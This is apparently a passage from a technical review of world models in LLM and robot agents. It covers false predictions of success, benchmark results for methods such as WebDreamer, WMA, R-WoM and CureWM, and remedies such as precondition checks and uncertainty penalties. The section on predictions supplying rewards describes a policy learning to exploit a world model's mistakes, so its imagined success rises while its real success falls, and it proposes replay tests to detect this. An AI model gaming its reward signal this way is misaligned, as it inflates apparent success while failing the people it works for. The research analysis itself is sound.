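An agent can benefit from a world model that overestimates success, because its choice among candidate actions depends only on how the predictions rank them. If a model predicts 60% and 90% for actions whose real chances are 20% and 70%, the agent still picks the better action, even though the overestimates are unequal. A ranking that is sometimes wrong can also help. In the earlier example with yes-or-no predictions, choosing among three candidates raised real success from 30% to 40%.

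The level of the predictions matters when the agent compares one with a fixed standard, as it does when deciding whether to act at all. If success is worth G, failure costs L, and doing nothing is worth zero, the agent should act only when the chance of success p satisfies

p > L / (G + L).

Suppose a successful action gains 1 (G = 1). If a failed click loses 0.05 in wasted time, clicking is worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 5%, and nearly any plausible action exceeds that threshold with or without an overestimate. If a wrong purchase loses 4, the threshold rises to 80%. An agent whose model predicts a 90% chance of success when the real chance is 50% would then make a purchase that loses 1.5 on average. Ending a task is a similar decision, because an agent that stops after wrongly concluding it has finished can't correct the mistake.

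### Gains with the models of 2024

The best-known gains come from WebDreamer and WMA, which both date from 2024 and used GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini as the policy. Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer on 233 VisualWebArena tasks and on two sets of about 100 tasks each on live websites, Online-Mind2Web and Mind2Web-Live. They also tried other world models, including Dreamer-7B, a small model they trained for the job. The table gives success rates in percent:

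| Tasks | No world model (reactive agent) | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2-VL-72B | Dreamer-7B | GPT-4o | No world model (tree search on the site itself) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 17.6 | 17.2 | 21.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 | 26.2 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 26.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 37.0 | – |
| Mind2Web-Live | 20.2 | 19.2 | 18.3 | 24.0 | 25.0 | – |

On VisualWebArena, GPT-4o's predictions raised the number of solved tasks from 41 to 55, while tree search, which uses real results instead of predictions, solved 61. (Another table in the paper differs by one task for the same GPT-4o setting, giving 23.2%.) Each set of tasks is small, but across all three sets the success rate rose from about 20% to 27%, which is unlikely to be chance if the runs were independent. On two of the three sets, the agent did slightly worse with the weakest world model, Qwen2-VL-7B, than with none.

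Some of this gain could come from evaluating the candidate actions a second time, even without predictions. Gu and colleagues tested this on shopping tasks by having the scorer rate the actions directly. Success rose a little, but much less than when the scorer rated predicted results.

Dreamer-7B did nearly as well as GPT-4o even though Gu and colleagues had removed failed interactions from its 3.1 million training examples. A model trained this way may well predict success for actions that would fail, so its results fit the idea that a biased predictor can still rank actions usefully.

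Chae and colleagues report similar gains for WMA on WebArena, with a limit of five actions per task. Success rose from 12.8% to 16.6% with GPT-4o as the policy and from 9.4% to 13.5% with GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4o-mini, success nearly doubled on map tasks, from 11.6% to 22.3%, but barely changed on shopping tasks. Chae and colleagues think shopping search results are harder to predict because they vary so much.

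They also compared different predictors on 200 of the tasks:

| What the value function rates | Success |
|---|---|
| The action alone, with no prediction | 18.0% |
| A prediction by GPT-4o-mini, prompted with two examples | 17.5% |
| A prediction of the full next page by a trained model | 14.5% |
| A prediction of the changes by a trained model (WMA) | 22.0% |

Only the last predictor helped. The one trained to write out whole pages solved seven fewer tasks than the agent without predictions.

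The model made many mistakes even though it raised the agent's success overall. Chae and colleagues sorted 50 of its wrong predictions by type, and 42% of them contained things that should not have been there, such as products the shop doesn't sell. Another 26% were wrong about how part of a page works. In one example, an unmet precondition led to a false success: the model predicted that a search would find the right items although the agent had not deleted the old text from the search box.

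On the map tasks, Chae and colleagues also tried showing the policy the predicted result of its action and asking it to revise the action if necessary. Success rose only from 11.6% to 13.4%, compared with 22.3% when the agent chose among several candidates. One possible reason is that to revise a single action, the policy must judge whether its predicted result is good enough, while choosing among candidates only requires ranking them.

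### Checking a purchase before making it

Li and colleagues tested a case in which the level of the prediction matters. In WebShop, checking out ends the episode, even if the agent has picked the wrong product. Before checking out, the agent asked the world model what would happen. If the model predicted success, the agent bought the product, and otherwise it kept shopping. The table gives success rates in percent for different limits on the number of checks:

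| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 32.4 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| Average of all seven agents | 30.2 | 34.7 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 33.7 |

All seven agents did better with checks than without, at every limit. But much of the average gain comes from GPT-4-turbo. Without it, the average gain from two checks falls from 4.6 points to 2.7.

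Allowing more checks often didn't help further. Li and colleagues attribute this to repeated checks changing the agent's behavior, which leads it into situations the world model predicts less well. False failures may also contribute, because an agent that already has the right product can lose it or run out of steps if the model keeps predicting that the purchase will fail. WebShop world models may be prone to this error, since Huang and colleagues found that theirs often failed to signal that a purchase was complete.

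These success rates don't show how many bad purchases the checks let through. They also don't show how much of the gain came from the predictions, because any rejection makes the agent look at more products before it buys. Researchers could measure the predictions' contribution by comparing the world model with a check that rejects purchases at random, equally often.

### When the predictions are perfect

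Perfect predictions help agents make single decisions. Chae and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten candidate actions on a WebArena page, only one of which matched what a person had done. The model picked that action 53% of the time, and 73% of the time when it also saw the page each action actually led to. But two studies from 2026 found much smaller gains over whole tasks, and some losses, which suggests that wrong predictions are not the main obstacle.

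Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models that process images and text an exact copy of the environment to experiment in. At each step, the agent could try an action in the copy or take it for real. The tasks were two puzzle games, navigation through rooms, and moving objects with a robot arm. The table gives the share of episodes in which each agent used the copy at least once, and its success rate with and without access to it, in percent:

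| Agent | Used the copy | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 40 | 36 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 47 | 48 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | over 99 | 35 | 27 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66 | 42 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53 | 40 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22 | 37 | 33 |

Six agents did worse when perfect foresight was available, and two did better. Qian and colleagues put the loss at up to 5% in their abstract, but Llama-4-Maverick lost 8 points. They also report that agents misused about 15% of the predictions and that, in a separate test with questions about pictures, some agents used simulation less than 1% of the time.

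False success can't explain the losses in the table, because the copy followed the same rules as the real environment. Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify what went wrong. The most common problems were agents repeating actions and planning over and over without progress. Agents that ran more simulations succeeded less often, although harder tasks probably also prompted more simulations. When the researchers required agents to simulate before acting, average success fell further on every task.

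These results apply less directly to WebDreamer, where a fixed program runs the simulations and compares the scores. Qian's agents had to decide when to simulate, what to try, and how to interpret the result. A capable model could benefit from simulating when a single mistake was fatal. In FrozenLake, a game where a wrong step drops the player into a hole, GPT-5's success rose from 77% to 89% with the exact copy. When GPT-5 had no copy and wrote its own prediction before each action, it reached 82%, a little under half of that gain.

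*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed loop closer to WebDreamer's. At each step, the policy proposed three actions and the same language model, prompted as a judge, chose one. In some runs, the judge also saw text predictions of each action's result. In others, it saw real future screenshots, which the researchers obtained by saving the virtual computer's state, trying each action, and restoring it. They repeated the test with step-by-step tutorials for each task. About a third came from websites and had been checked by people, and a model with web search wrote the rest.

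The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen3-VL-32B on 360 OSWorld tasks, with up to 50 actions per task. The ranges cover different numbers of look-ahead steps. R-WoM is another method that predicts results in text.

| What the judge sees besides the actions | Without tutorials | With tutorials |
|---|---|---|
| No future states | 47.4 | 57.4 |
| Text predictions, WebDreamer method | 47.0–47.5 | – |
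| Text predictions, R-WoM method | 48.2–49.4 | 51.5–54.0 |
| Real future screenshots | 46.8–50.6 | 57.5–58.0 |

Tutorials helped far more than any look-ahead. Once the agent had a tutorial, even perfect predictions, in the form of real screenshots, added almost nothing, probably because a tutorial already describes what the right actions lead to. In a sample of 40 tasks that the agent solved only with real screenshots, the tutorials had left out steps, which supports this explanation.

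Without tutorials, real screenshots from two steps ahead raised success by 3 to 4 points, while those from one step ahead made little difference. WebDreamer's text predictions didn't help at either distance. WebDreamer's gains from 2024 therefore didn't carry over to this newer model and different tasks, although Nguyen and colleagues had to adapt the method from websites to desktop programs.

Text predictions sometimes made the agent less successful. When only the judge had the tutorial, one-step R-WoM predictions lowered the rate of success within 15 actions from 45.2% to 36.4%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to made-up content in the predictions. But with a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, the full system did about equally well on OSWorld with or without text predictions.

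Nguyen and colleagues also used a Gemini model to classify 2,116 failed runs in which the judge had seen the real future. In the most common failure, the policy and the judge decided that an unfinished task was done, and the judge chose to stop. The second most common was failing to recognize progress, which often led the judge to repeat an action that had already failed. These judges overestimated success even when they saw the true result, so a more accurate world model can't correct that error. But all the models tested came from the Qwen family, and none of the judges had been trained to use future states, so other judges might gain more.

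### Training an agent to predict

Researchers also use prediction to train the policy itself, in the hope that a model that can predict the effects of its actions will choose better ones. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit comes from learning correct predictions. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to predict the next observation in ALFWorld, rewarding predictions more the closer they were to a target text.

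One version of the training used the correct next observation as the target. Another used a real observation from an unrelated step, so the model learned wrong predictions. In a third version, a coin flip decided each reward. The researchers then tested the models as ordinary agents that chose from a list of valid actions without simulating them first.

| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
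|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Correct observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Compared with correct training, training on mismatched observations lowered prediction accuracy by almost 30 points but lowered success by less than 3 points. Training on mismatched observations still gave 89% of the improvement that correct training gave over the untrained model, and training with random rewards gave 73%. A different training method, in which the model learned from a copy of itself that had seen the target, gave a similar result.

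When the agents had to write their own actions without a list, the agent with correct training had a 9.0% success rate, compared with 14.5% for mismatched observations and 14.3% for random rewards. It also failed to carry out an action on 65% of its steps, compared with 50% for the agent with mismatched training. These failures include unmet preconditions and badly worded commands, so learning what actions do had not made the agent better at choosing ones it could carry out.

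Che and colleagues found that all the trained agents considered more alternatives before acting and spent less time repeating themselves. With the list of actions, the share of steps spent in repeated cycles fell from 25% to between 2% and 6%. These changes could explain much of the improvement even if the agents learned nothing new about the environment. But the mismatched observations still came from ALFWorld, so the model could have learned from them what the game's rooms and objects are like.

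The agents in this audit didn't use predictions to compare candidates, so it doesn't show that predictions are useless at decision time. But it weakens the inference from better task performance to better prediction. The audit also measures prediction accuracy across all actions together, so it doesn't show whether training changed the false success rate.

### A critic for predicted states

If the judge is the weak point, one remedy is to train it. A critic that learns to value predicted next states, the approach in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, can in principle make up for some of the world model's optimism. The important choice is what the critic learns from. If it learns from real outcomes, its value for a predicted state ŝ should approach

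V(ŝ) = P(the action really succeeds | the world model predicted ŝ).

In the 1,000-action example from the measurement section, 79% of the actions that the model predicted would succeed did succeed, as did 23% of those it predicted would fail. A critic trained on those outcomes would learn the values 0.79 and 0.23. This corrects the estimated chance of success, which helps with decisions such as whether to place an order. The critic can't separate the 180 false successes from the 665 real ones if their predictions look the same, so it doesn't improve the ranking of those candidates.

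WMA's value function is a more limited example, because its training targets measure how far along a step is in a successful demonstration. On WebArena, agents succeeded slightly more often with this trained function (13.5%) than with a prompted GPT-4o-mini in its place (12.7%).

### When predictions supply the rewards

False predictions of success become more dangerous when an agent trains inside the world model and the predicted outcomes determine its rewards. Suppose a policy can order with a blank address, which always fails, or fill in the address first, which works 80% of the time. The world model predicts success for 90% of the blank orders and 80% of the orders with an address. Training then pushes the policy towards leaving the address blank, so its success rate rises towards 90% in the world model while its real success rate falls towards zero.

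A planner that chooses a bad action gets an error page from the real shop and can try something else. When an agent trains inside the world model, the error page may never appear, and each update makes the agent choose the bad action more often. This may be part of why training on imagined Diplomacy games worked less well than training on real ones.

An unreliable predictor doesn't always harm the agent. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 successful episodes from either the real environment or a world model. In ScienceWorld, both sets produced equally successful agents, and in WebShop the world model's episodes were also competitive. The agents imitated a fixed set of episodes, which gives a policy less opportunity to exploit the world model's errors than reinforcement learning does.

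WebEvolver (2025) and DynaWeb (2026) train web agents on imagined experience, in which a world model generates the pages. Researchers can test such systems directly for false success by replaying a sample of imagined successes on a website they can reset, both before and after training. If the optimism gap grows, the policy is learning to exploit the world model's mistakes. Measuring the agent's real success can't replace this test, because Che and colleagues saw it rise even when a coin flip decided the rewards.

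## What reduces false predictions of success?

A world model that predicted failure for every action would have a false success rate of zero, but an agent that relied on it would never act. A lower false success rate is therefore useful only if the model doesn't also predict failure for too many actions that would have worked. The acceptable number depends on how harmful it is to skip a working action compared with attempting one that fails.

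Of the 1,000 actions in the measurement section, 700 succeed. The world model has a false success rate of 60% and a false failure rate of 5%. Suppose the agent carries out only the actions that the model predicts will succeed, and a remedy cuts the false success rate to 20% but raises the false failure rate to 15%.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing actions carried out | 180 | 60 | 120 fewer |
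| Good actions blocked | 35 | 105 | 70 more |
| Precision of predicted success | 79% | 91% | +12 points |

If a failed action loses L and a wrongly blocked one loses B, the remedy is worth using when 120L > 70B, that is, when L is more than 0.58 times B. In the earlier example, a success was worth 1, so blocking a good action loses 1 if the agent has no other way to reach its goal. The remedy is then worth using for purchases, which lose 4 when they fail, but not for clicks, which lose 0.05.

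The mix of actions matters too. If s is the share of actions that succeed, the remedy pays when

L / B > (s × rise in false failure rate) / ((1 − s) × fall in false success rate).

If 95% of the proposed actions would succeed, filtering them is worthwhile only if a failed action does at least 4.75 times as much harm as blocking one that would have worked. That threshold drops to 0.11 times if only 30% would succeed. The same remedy can therefore be a poor filter for the actions a competent agent chooses but a good one for a planner's list of candidates.

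The false failure rate shows whether a remedy has made the model more accurate or just more pessimistic. Changing two-thirds of the predicted successes to failures at random would also cut the false success rate to 20%, but it would raise the false failure rate to 68%. Most studies of remedies report how many tasks the agent completes instead of either rate, and task completion can rise even when the predictions don't improve.

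### Checking preconditions

A world model can catch unmet preconditions by checking whether an action can work before predicting its effects. In *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained one small language model to list an action's preconditions and another to list its effects. GPT-4 then compares the preconditions with a description of the current state, and the action counts as valid only if the description covers all of them. If the action is valid, GPT-4 adds the effects to the description and removes anything that contradicts them.

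A strict precondition check treats missing information as a reason to reject an action. In the kettle example, a model that predicts the next page can predict a confirmation page even though the description doesn't show whether the address field is filled. A strict check would find no evidence that it is filled and reject the click, which gives the agent a reason to scroll down and look. However, the check also produces more false failures when the description leaves out something obvious, and it can approve an action that will fail if the first model doesn't list a precondition.

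The system correctly judged whether an action was valid for 81.5% of 200 cooking actions, half of which were valid. Xie and colleagues don't say how many of the 37 errors were invalid actions judged valid, so the false success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 37%. They also didn't compare the system with a single model that answers directly, so the result doesn't show that the separate check reduces errors. They didn't test the system with an agent carrying out tasks, and because GPT-4 wrote the cooking plans used for training and testing, the score measures agreement with GPT-4's account of cooking rather than with events in a kitchen.

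An agent can also learn preconditions from its own failures. In *WALL-E 2.0*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model predict whether each action would succeed, then compared the predictions with what happened. A language model read the recorded actions and wrote rules such as "making an item fails if no table is nearby". It also recorded which materials each item required and where the agent had seen objects, so later predictions could use information the agent could no longer see. It then turned this knowledge into short Python functions.

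When the agent proposes an action, the functions check it against the current state. If their result differs from the language model's prediction, the result replaces the prediction. If the action is predicted to fail, the agent receives the reason and a suggestion, and can revise the action until it passes the check or the agent reaches a limit.

The learned rules corrected up to 92.3% of the language model's wrong predictions in Mars, a game similar to Minecraft that changes some of the usual rules. Many of these corrections were probably of false successes, because the prompt for writing action rules covers only conditions under which an action fails. But Zhou and colleagues don't separate false successes from false failures. Their measure also leaves out predictions that were right until a rule changed them. A rule that predicted failure for every action would therefore correct every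 false success, and the measure would not count the actions it blocked that would have succeeded.

The system normally keeps only a small set of rules that together correct the most errors. When the researchers skipped this step, the average reward in Mars fell from 6.7 to 1.5, below the 3.6 the agent earned without a world model. They attribute the drop to noisy or conflicting rules.

The evidence for better task performance is stronger:

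| Setup in Mars | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 3.6 |
| Agent with a language model as world model | 3.8 |
| Agent with the learned rules in its own prompt | 5.5 |
| Agent with a world model corrected by the rules | 6.7 |

The uncorrected world model added almost nothing, so most of the gain came from the rules. The rules also helped more when used to check predictions than when given to the agent as extra text. In ALFWorld, the full system completed 98% of the 134 tasks, compared with 95% for the best earlier methods, a difference of about four tasks. The approach needs an environment where the agent's failures do little harm while it learns, such as a sandbox rather than a live shop.

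A small neural network trained on real transitions can also check the language model's predictions. In *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) used such a network for tasks made up of linked steps, each of which is pending, active, completed, failed or skipped. The network predicts whether each available action is valid, how risky it is, and how it will change the steps. The language model receives some of these predictions, chooses an action, and predicts the result. If its prediction differs too much from the network's, the language model has to reconsider.

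In live runs with GPT-4o-mini, adding the network reduced the share of steps whose status the agent predicted wrongly from 17.6% to 3.5%. This share counts errors in both directions, so it doesn't establish how much false predictions of success fell. Task success was 100% with or without the network, so these tasks were too easy to show whether better predictions help. Runs with the network used about 20% more tokens. On a separate task that involved following links in a database, the network reduced wrong predictions much less, from 88.8% to 79.7%, and success rose from 83.3% to 87.2%.

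The rule for comparing the two predictions checks whether they change the same steps, but not whether they change them in the same way. If the language model predicts that a step will be completed and the network predicts that it will fail, both have changed that step, so the rule counts them as agreeing. The network's separate estimates of validity and risk could still reveal the mistake.

Song and Cai tested these parts separately, but mostly in a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini's behavior rather than with the model itself. In that program, adding the validity estimates alone cut the share of invalid actions from 17.0% to 8.7% but raised task success by only one point.

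### Supplying missing knowledge

A world model can't check a precondition it has no information about. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving the model tutorials for the website or program. The system turns the task into a search query, retrieves passages with similar meaning, and uses a language model to rank them by relevance. The world model receives the best passages, then predicts several steps ahead for each candidate action. It ranks the predicted sequences against one another because separate scores often fail to distinguish between plausible sequences.

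They tested the system on 87 OSWorld tasks and 113 WebArena tasks for which tutorials were available. The table shows average success rates over three runs, in percent:

| Model and benchmark | Agent alone | Tutorials for the policy | WebDreamer | R-WoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, OSWorld | 26.4 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, WebArena | 21.8 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OSWorld | 22.4 | 22.2 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
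| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, WebArena | 27.7 | 30.7 | 29.8 | 33.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OSWorld | 28.5 | 27.8 | 31.2 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, WebArena | 28.9 | 32.8 | 31.9 | 34.6 |

R-WoM scored highest in every row, beating the next best method by 1.8 to 7.3 points. Mei and colleagues report this as a relative gain of 5.6% to 23.4%. Tutorials probably account for part of the gain, since success rose further when people chose the most relevant tutorial by hand. But R-WoM also differs from WebDreamer in how it simulates and ranks actions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the tutorials.

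The system can still help when no tutorials exist. The researchers generated about 1,300 tutorials from recordings of other tasks. With these tutorials and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system had a 49.3% success rate on OSWorld, compared with 45.8% for the agent alone and 46.4% for WebDreamer.

These results show higher task success, and a side test found that retrieved tutorials helped models write plans closer to the documented procedure. Neither measures false predictions of success. A model might learn from a tutorial that a shop requires an address for every order, but not whether the address field is empty now. Tutorials mostly describe steps that work, so they may also leave out what happens when the user skips one.

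In later OSWorld tests by Nguyen and colleagues, agents with detailed tutorials succeeded less often when R-WoM's text predictions were added. Those tutorials gave step-by-step instructions for each task, while the passages R-WoM retrieves may be less specific. When a good tutorial exists, giving it to the policy may therefore help more than using it to improve the world model.

### Training on failures

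The best direct evidence that a remedy lowers false success comes from CureWM, the repair method for robot models in *World Models Dream of Success*. The researchers trained the model further on altered demonstrations, both the ones that failed in execution and the ones that still worked. On the Goal tasks in simulation, they compared the result with a model that had the same amount of further training on the original data:

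| | Original data | CureWM |
|---|---|---|
| False success rate | 79.5% | 30.2% |
| False failure rate | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Chance of ranking a good action above a bad one | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Among 1,000 actions, 700 of which would succeed, these changes would block 148 more failing actions and 49 more successful ones. The repair would be worthwhile if taking a failing action did more than 0.33 times as much harm as blocking a successful one. But the repaired model still rejects 38% of the actions that work. Three other training runs gave higher false success rates, between 38% and 43%.

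The variant from the measurement section that labeled every altered action a failure shows why developers shouldn't skip the execution step. Its false success rate was only 10.3% on the altered training actions, compared with 16.9% for CureWM, but it was 57.9% on new actions, nearly twice CureWM's 30.2%. The variant also gave successful actions in the training data an average value of only 0.15. A developer who checked only false success on the training data would have chosen the worse model.

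The repair's effect also depended on the type of failure. For actions with a weak grip, the model became much better at distinguishing success from failure, and the false failure rate rose by less than one percentage point. For actions with a tilted wrist, the model became better at ranking them, but the false failure rate rose from 35% to 68%. When the researchers left wrist tilts out of the training data, the false success rate on one group of wrist-tilt failures rose from 58% to 70%, so training a model on some types of failure doesn't guarantee that it will recognize others.

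False predictions of success also fell on a real robot arm. Before the repair, human raters judged that 8 of 15 videos predicted for failing actions showed success, and afterwards they judged that none did.

Better predictions didn't make the robots more successful. Across four groups of simulated tasks, average success was 96.6% with CureWM and 96.8% with the comparison model. In a simulated kitchen, brief training on altered grasps reduced successful drawer openings from 28 of 30 to 17 of 30. The same model predicts results and chooses actions, so the failed examples may also have taught it to act badly. When the researchers stopped it from learning to produce the failed actions but let it keep learning from their results, successful drawer openings rose to 20 of 30, and successful cabinet closings rose from 23 to 30.

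Language agents that use one model as both policy and world model could have the same problem if developers train that model on failures. A text version of CureWM would be easy to build in ALFWorld. Researchers could replay a successful game up to a chosen step, replace the next action with one whose precondition is unmet, and record the game's response. They should also keep altered actions that succeed, so that the model doesn't learn to treat every unusual action as a failure.

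### Using the model's uncertainty

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldEvolver, a system that improves a world model's predictions without further training and hides low-confidence ones. Its memory stores every action the agent takes, along with the observations before and after it. To predict the result of a new action, the system gives the world model the five stored actions with the most similar wording. When a prediction is wrong, a language model writes a general rule to prevent the mistake, and the system drops rules that later observations contradict often enough.

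The world model's confidence in a prediction of n tokens is their geometric mean probability:

q = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

The agent first drafts an action, then sees the prediction only if q is above a set threshold. Either way, it chooses again before acting. The table shows the percentage of tasks that an agent solved at least once in five attempts. ReAct and ReflAct are two ways of prompting the agent.

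| Agent and environment | No world model | Memory, no confidence gate | Memory and gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, ReAct, ALFWorld | 23.9 | 24.6 | 26.1 |
| Gemma-4-26B, ReflAct, ALFWorld | 26.1 | 24.6 | 27.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B, ReAct, ScienceWorld | 44.4 | 46.7 | 52.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B, ReflAct, ScienceWorld | 42.2 | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct, ALFWorld | 49.3 | 43.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReflAct, ALFWorld | 50.0 | 44.8 | 47.0 |
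| GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct, ScienceWorld | 65.6 | 62.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReflAct, ScienceWorld | 60.0 | 62.2 | 63.3 |

The gate improved on memory alone in all eight rows. Compared with having no world model, the full system helped Gemma in all four settings but GPT-5.4-mini in only two, and the confidence intervals for GPT-5.4-mini overlap in every setting. Many of the differences are small. The evaluation used 134 ALFWorld tasks and 90 ScienceWorld tasks, so a gain of 1.5 points in ALFWorld is only two tasks.

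Averaged over the eight rows, the agents' success rate was 45.2% without a world model, 44.7% with memory alone and 47.5% with the gate. Memory alone didn't raise average success, even though it raised Gemma's exact-match score in ALFWorld from 3.6% to 52.9%.

These tests don't show whether the gate reduced false predictions of success. Its place in the loop suggests that it may mainly help by hiding false predictions of failure. The agent has already drafted an action when it asks for a prediction, so a false prediction of success encourages it to continue, and hiding that prediction won't necessarily stop the action. A false prediction of failure can lead the agent to abandon a good draft, and hiding it would prevent this. If this is the gate's main effect, it could raise task success without blocking many failing actions.

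A model can also be confident in the wording of a prediction without being confident in the outcome. It may assign high probability to the text of a confirmation page after a click on "Place order", so a false success can pass the gate with a high score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the link between confidence and accuracy may vary between models and environments. Their memory search compares only the words of the actions, so it can also miss conditions that decide whether an action will work.

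Another option is to lower the score of an uncertain action instead of hiding its prediction. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, do this when training a policy on recorded data, without new interaction. Both use several world models to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. MOPO takes the largest standard deviation that any of the models predicts and subtracts a penalty based on it from the predicted reward:

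adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. MOReL is stricter: if the models' predictions differ by more than a threshold, it treats the action as leading to a bad state from which the policy can't continue. Both methods come from reinforcement learning with numerical states, so they provide no direct evidence about language models.

The kettle example shows how a penalty could help a language agent. The agent's three simulations of the click scored 1, 1 and 0, for an average of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47. With λ = 0.5, subtracting λ times the standard deviation from the average gives an adjusted score of 0.43. Typing the address scored 0.5 every time, so it receives no penalty and now ranks first.

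If all three simulations had wrongly predicted a confirmation, there would have been no penalty. Penalizing disagreement can therefore reduce errors that vary between predictions, including some of those that selection exaggerates, but not a mistake the model makes every time. It can also rule out a good action just because the action is unfamiliar. *World Models Dream of Success* draws the same distinction between cautious decisions and accurate predictions.

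### Asking for a second judgment

The easiest way to reduce self-attribution bias is to have the model judge the action in a new conversation. This can remove the effect of how the action is presented, but it gives the model no new information about whether the action will work. The reviewers that Kaddour and colleagues studied were far too optimistic even in new conversations.

Prompts can also tell the reviewer to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work is correct. Kaddour and colleagues found that this gave the best-calibrated estimates of the approaches they tried. But their agents solved only 22% to 35% of the tasks, so almost anything that lowered the estimates would have improved calibration. A reviewer that gave every patch a 28% chance would have been close to the average success rate without finding any bugs. A more useful test would check whether such prompts lower the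 estimates more for failing patches than for working ones.

More specific instructions may work better. Bohnet and colleagues, for example, raised task success with instructions to check the preconditions of each action. But such instructions depend on written rules that few websites provide.

WAC, a web agent, adds a judge that reads the predicted result of an action and can send the action back for revision, so the policy can repair a bad action instead of only choosing among its first ideas. But the judge sees only the world model's prediction. If the model wrongly predicts an ordinary confirmation page for an order without an address, the judge may find nothing to correct. In the most similar test by Chae and colleagues, revising a single action based on its predicted result also helped little, raising success on map tasks by less than two points.

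Using a different model as the judge could reveal mistakes that the policy and world model share, but only if the judge doesn't make them too. Suppose two judges each have a false success rate of 60% and a false failure rate of 5%, and the agent acts only if both predict success. If their errors are independent, the combined false success rate falls to 36% and the false failure rate rises to nearly 10%. For the 1,000 actions above, using both judges blocks 72 more failing actions and 33 more good ones than one judge would alone.

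If both judges miss exactly the same failures but wrongly reject different good actions, the second judge blocks 35 more good actions and no more failing ones. In Kaddour and colleagues' small comparison, GPT and Gemini were about as optimistic about each other's patches as about their own. This gives some reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that they missed the same failures. Developers could measure the overlap by giving both models the same failed actions from an agent's log and counting how many failures neither model predicts.
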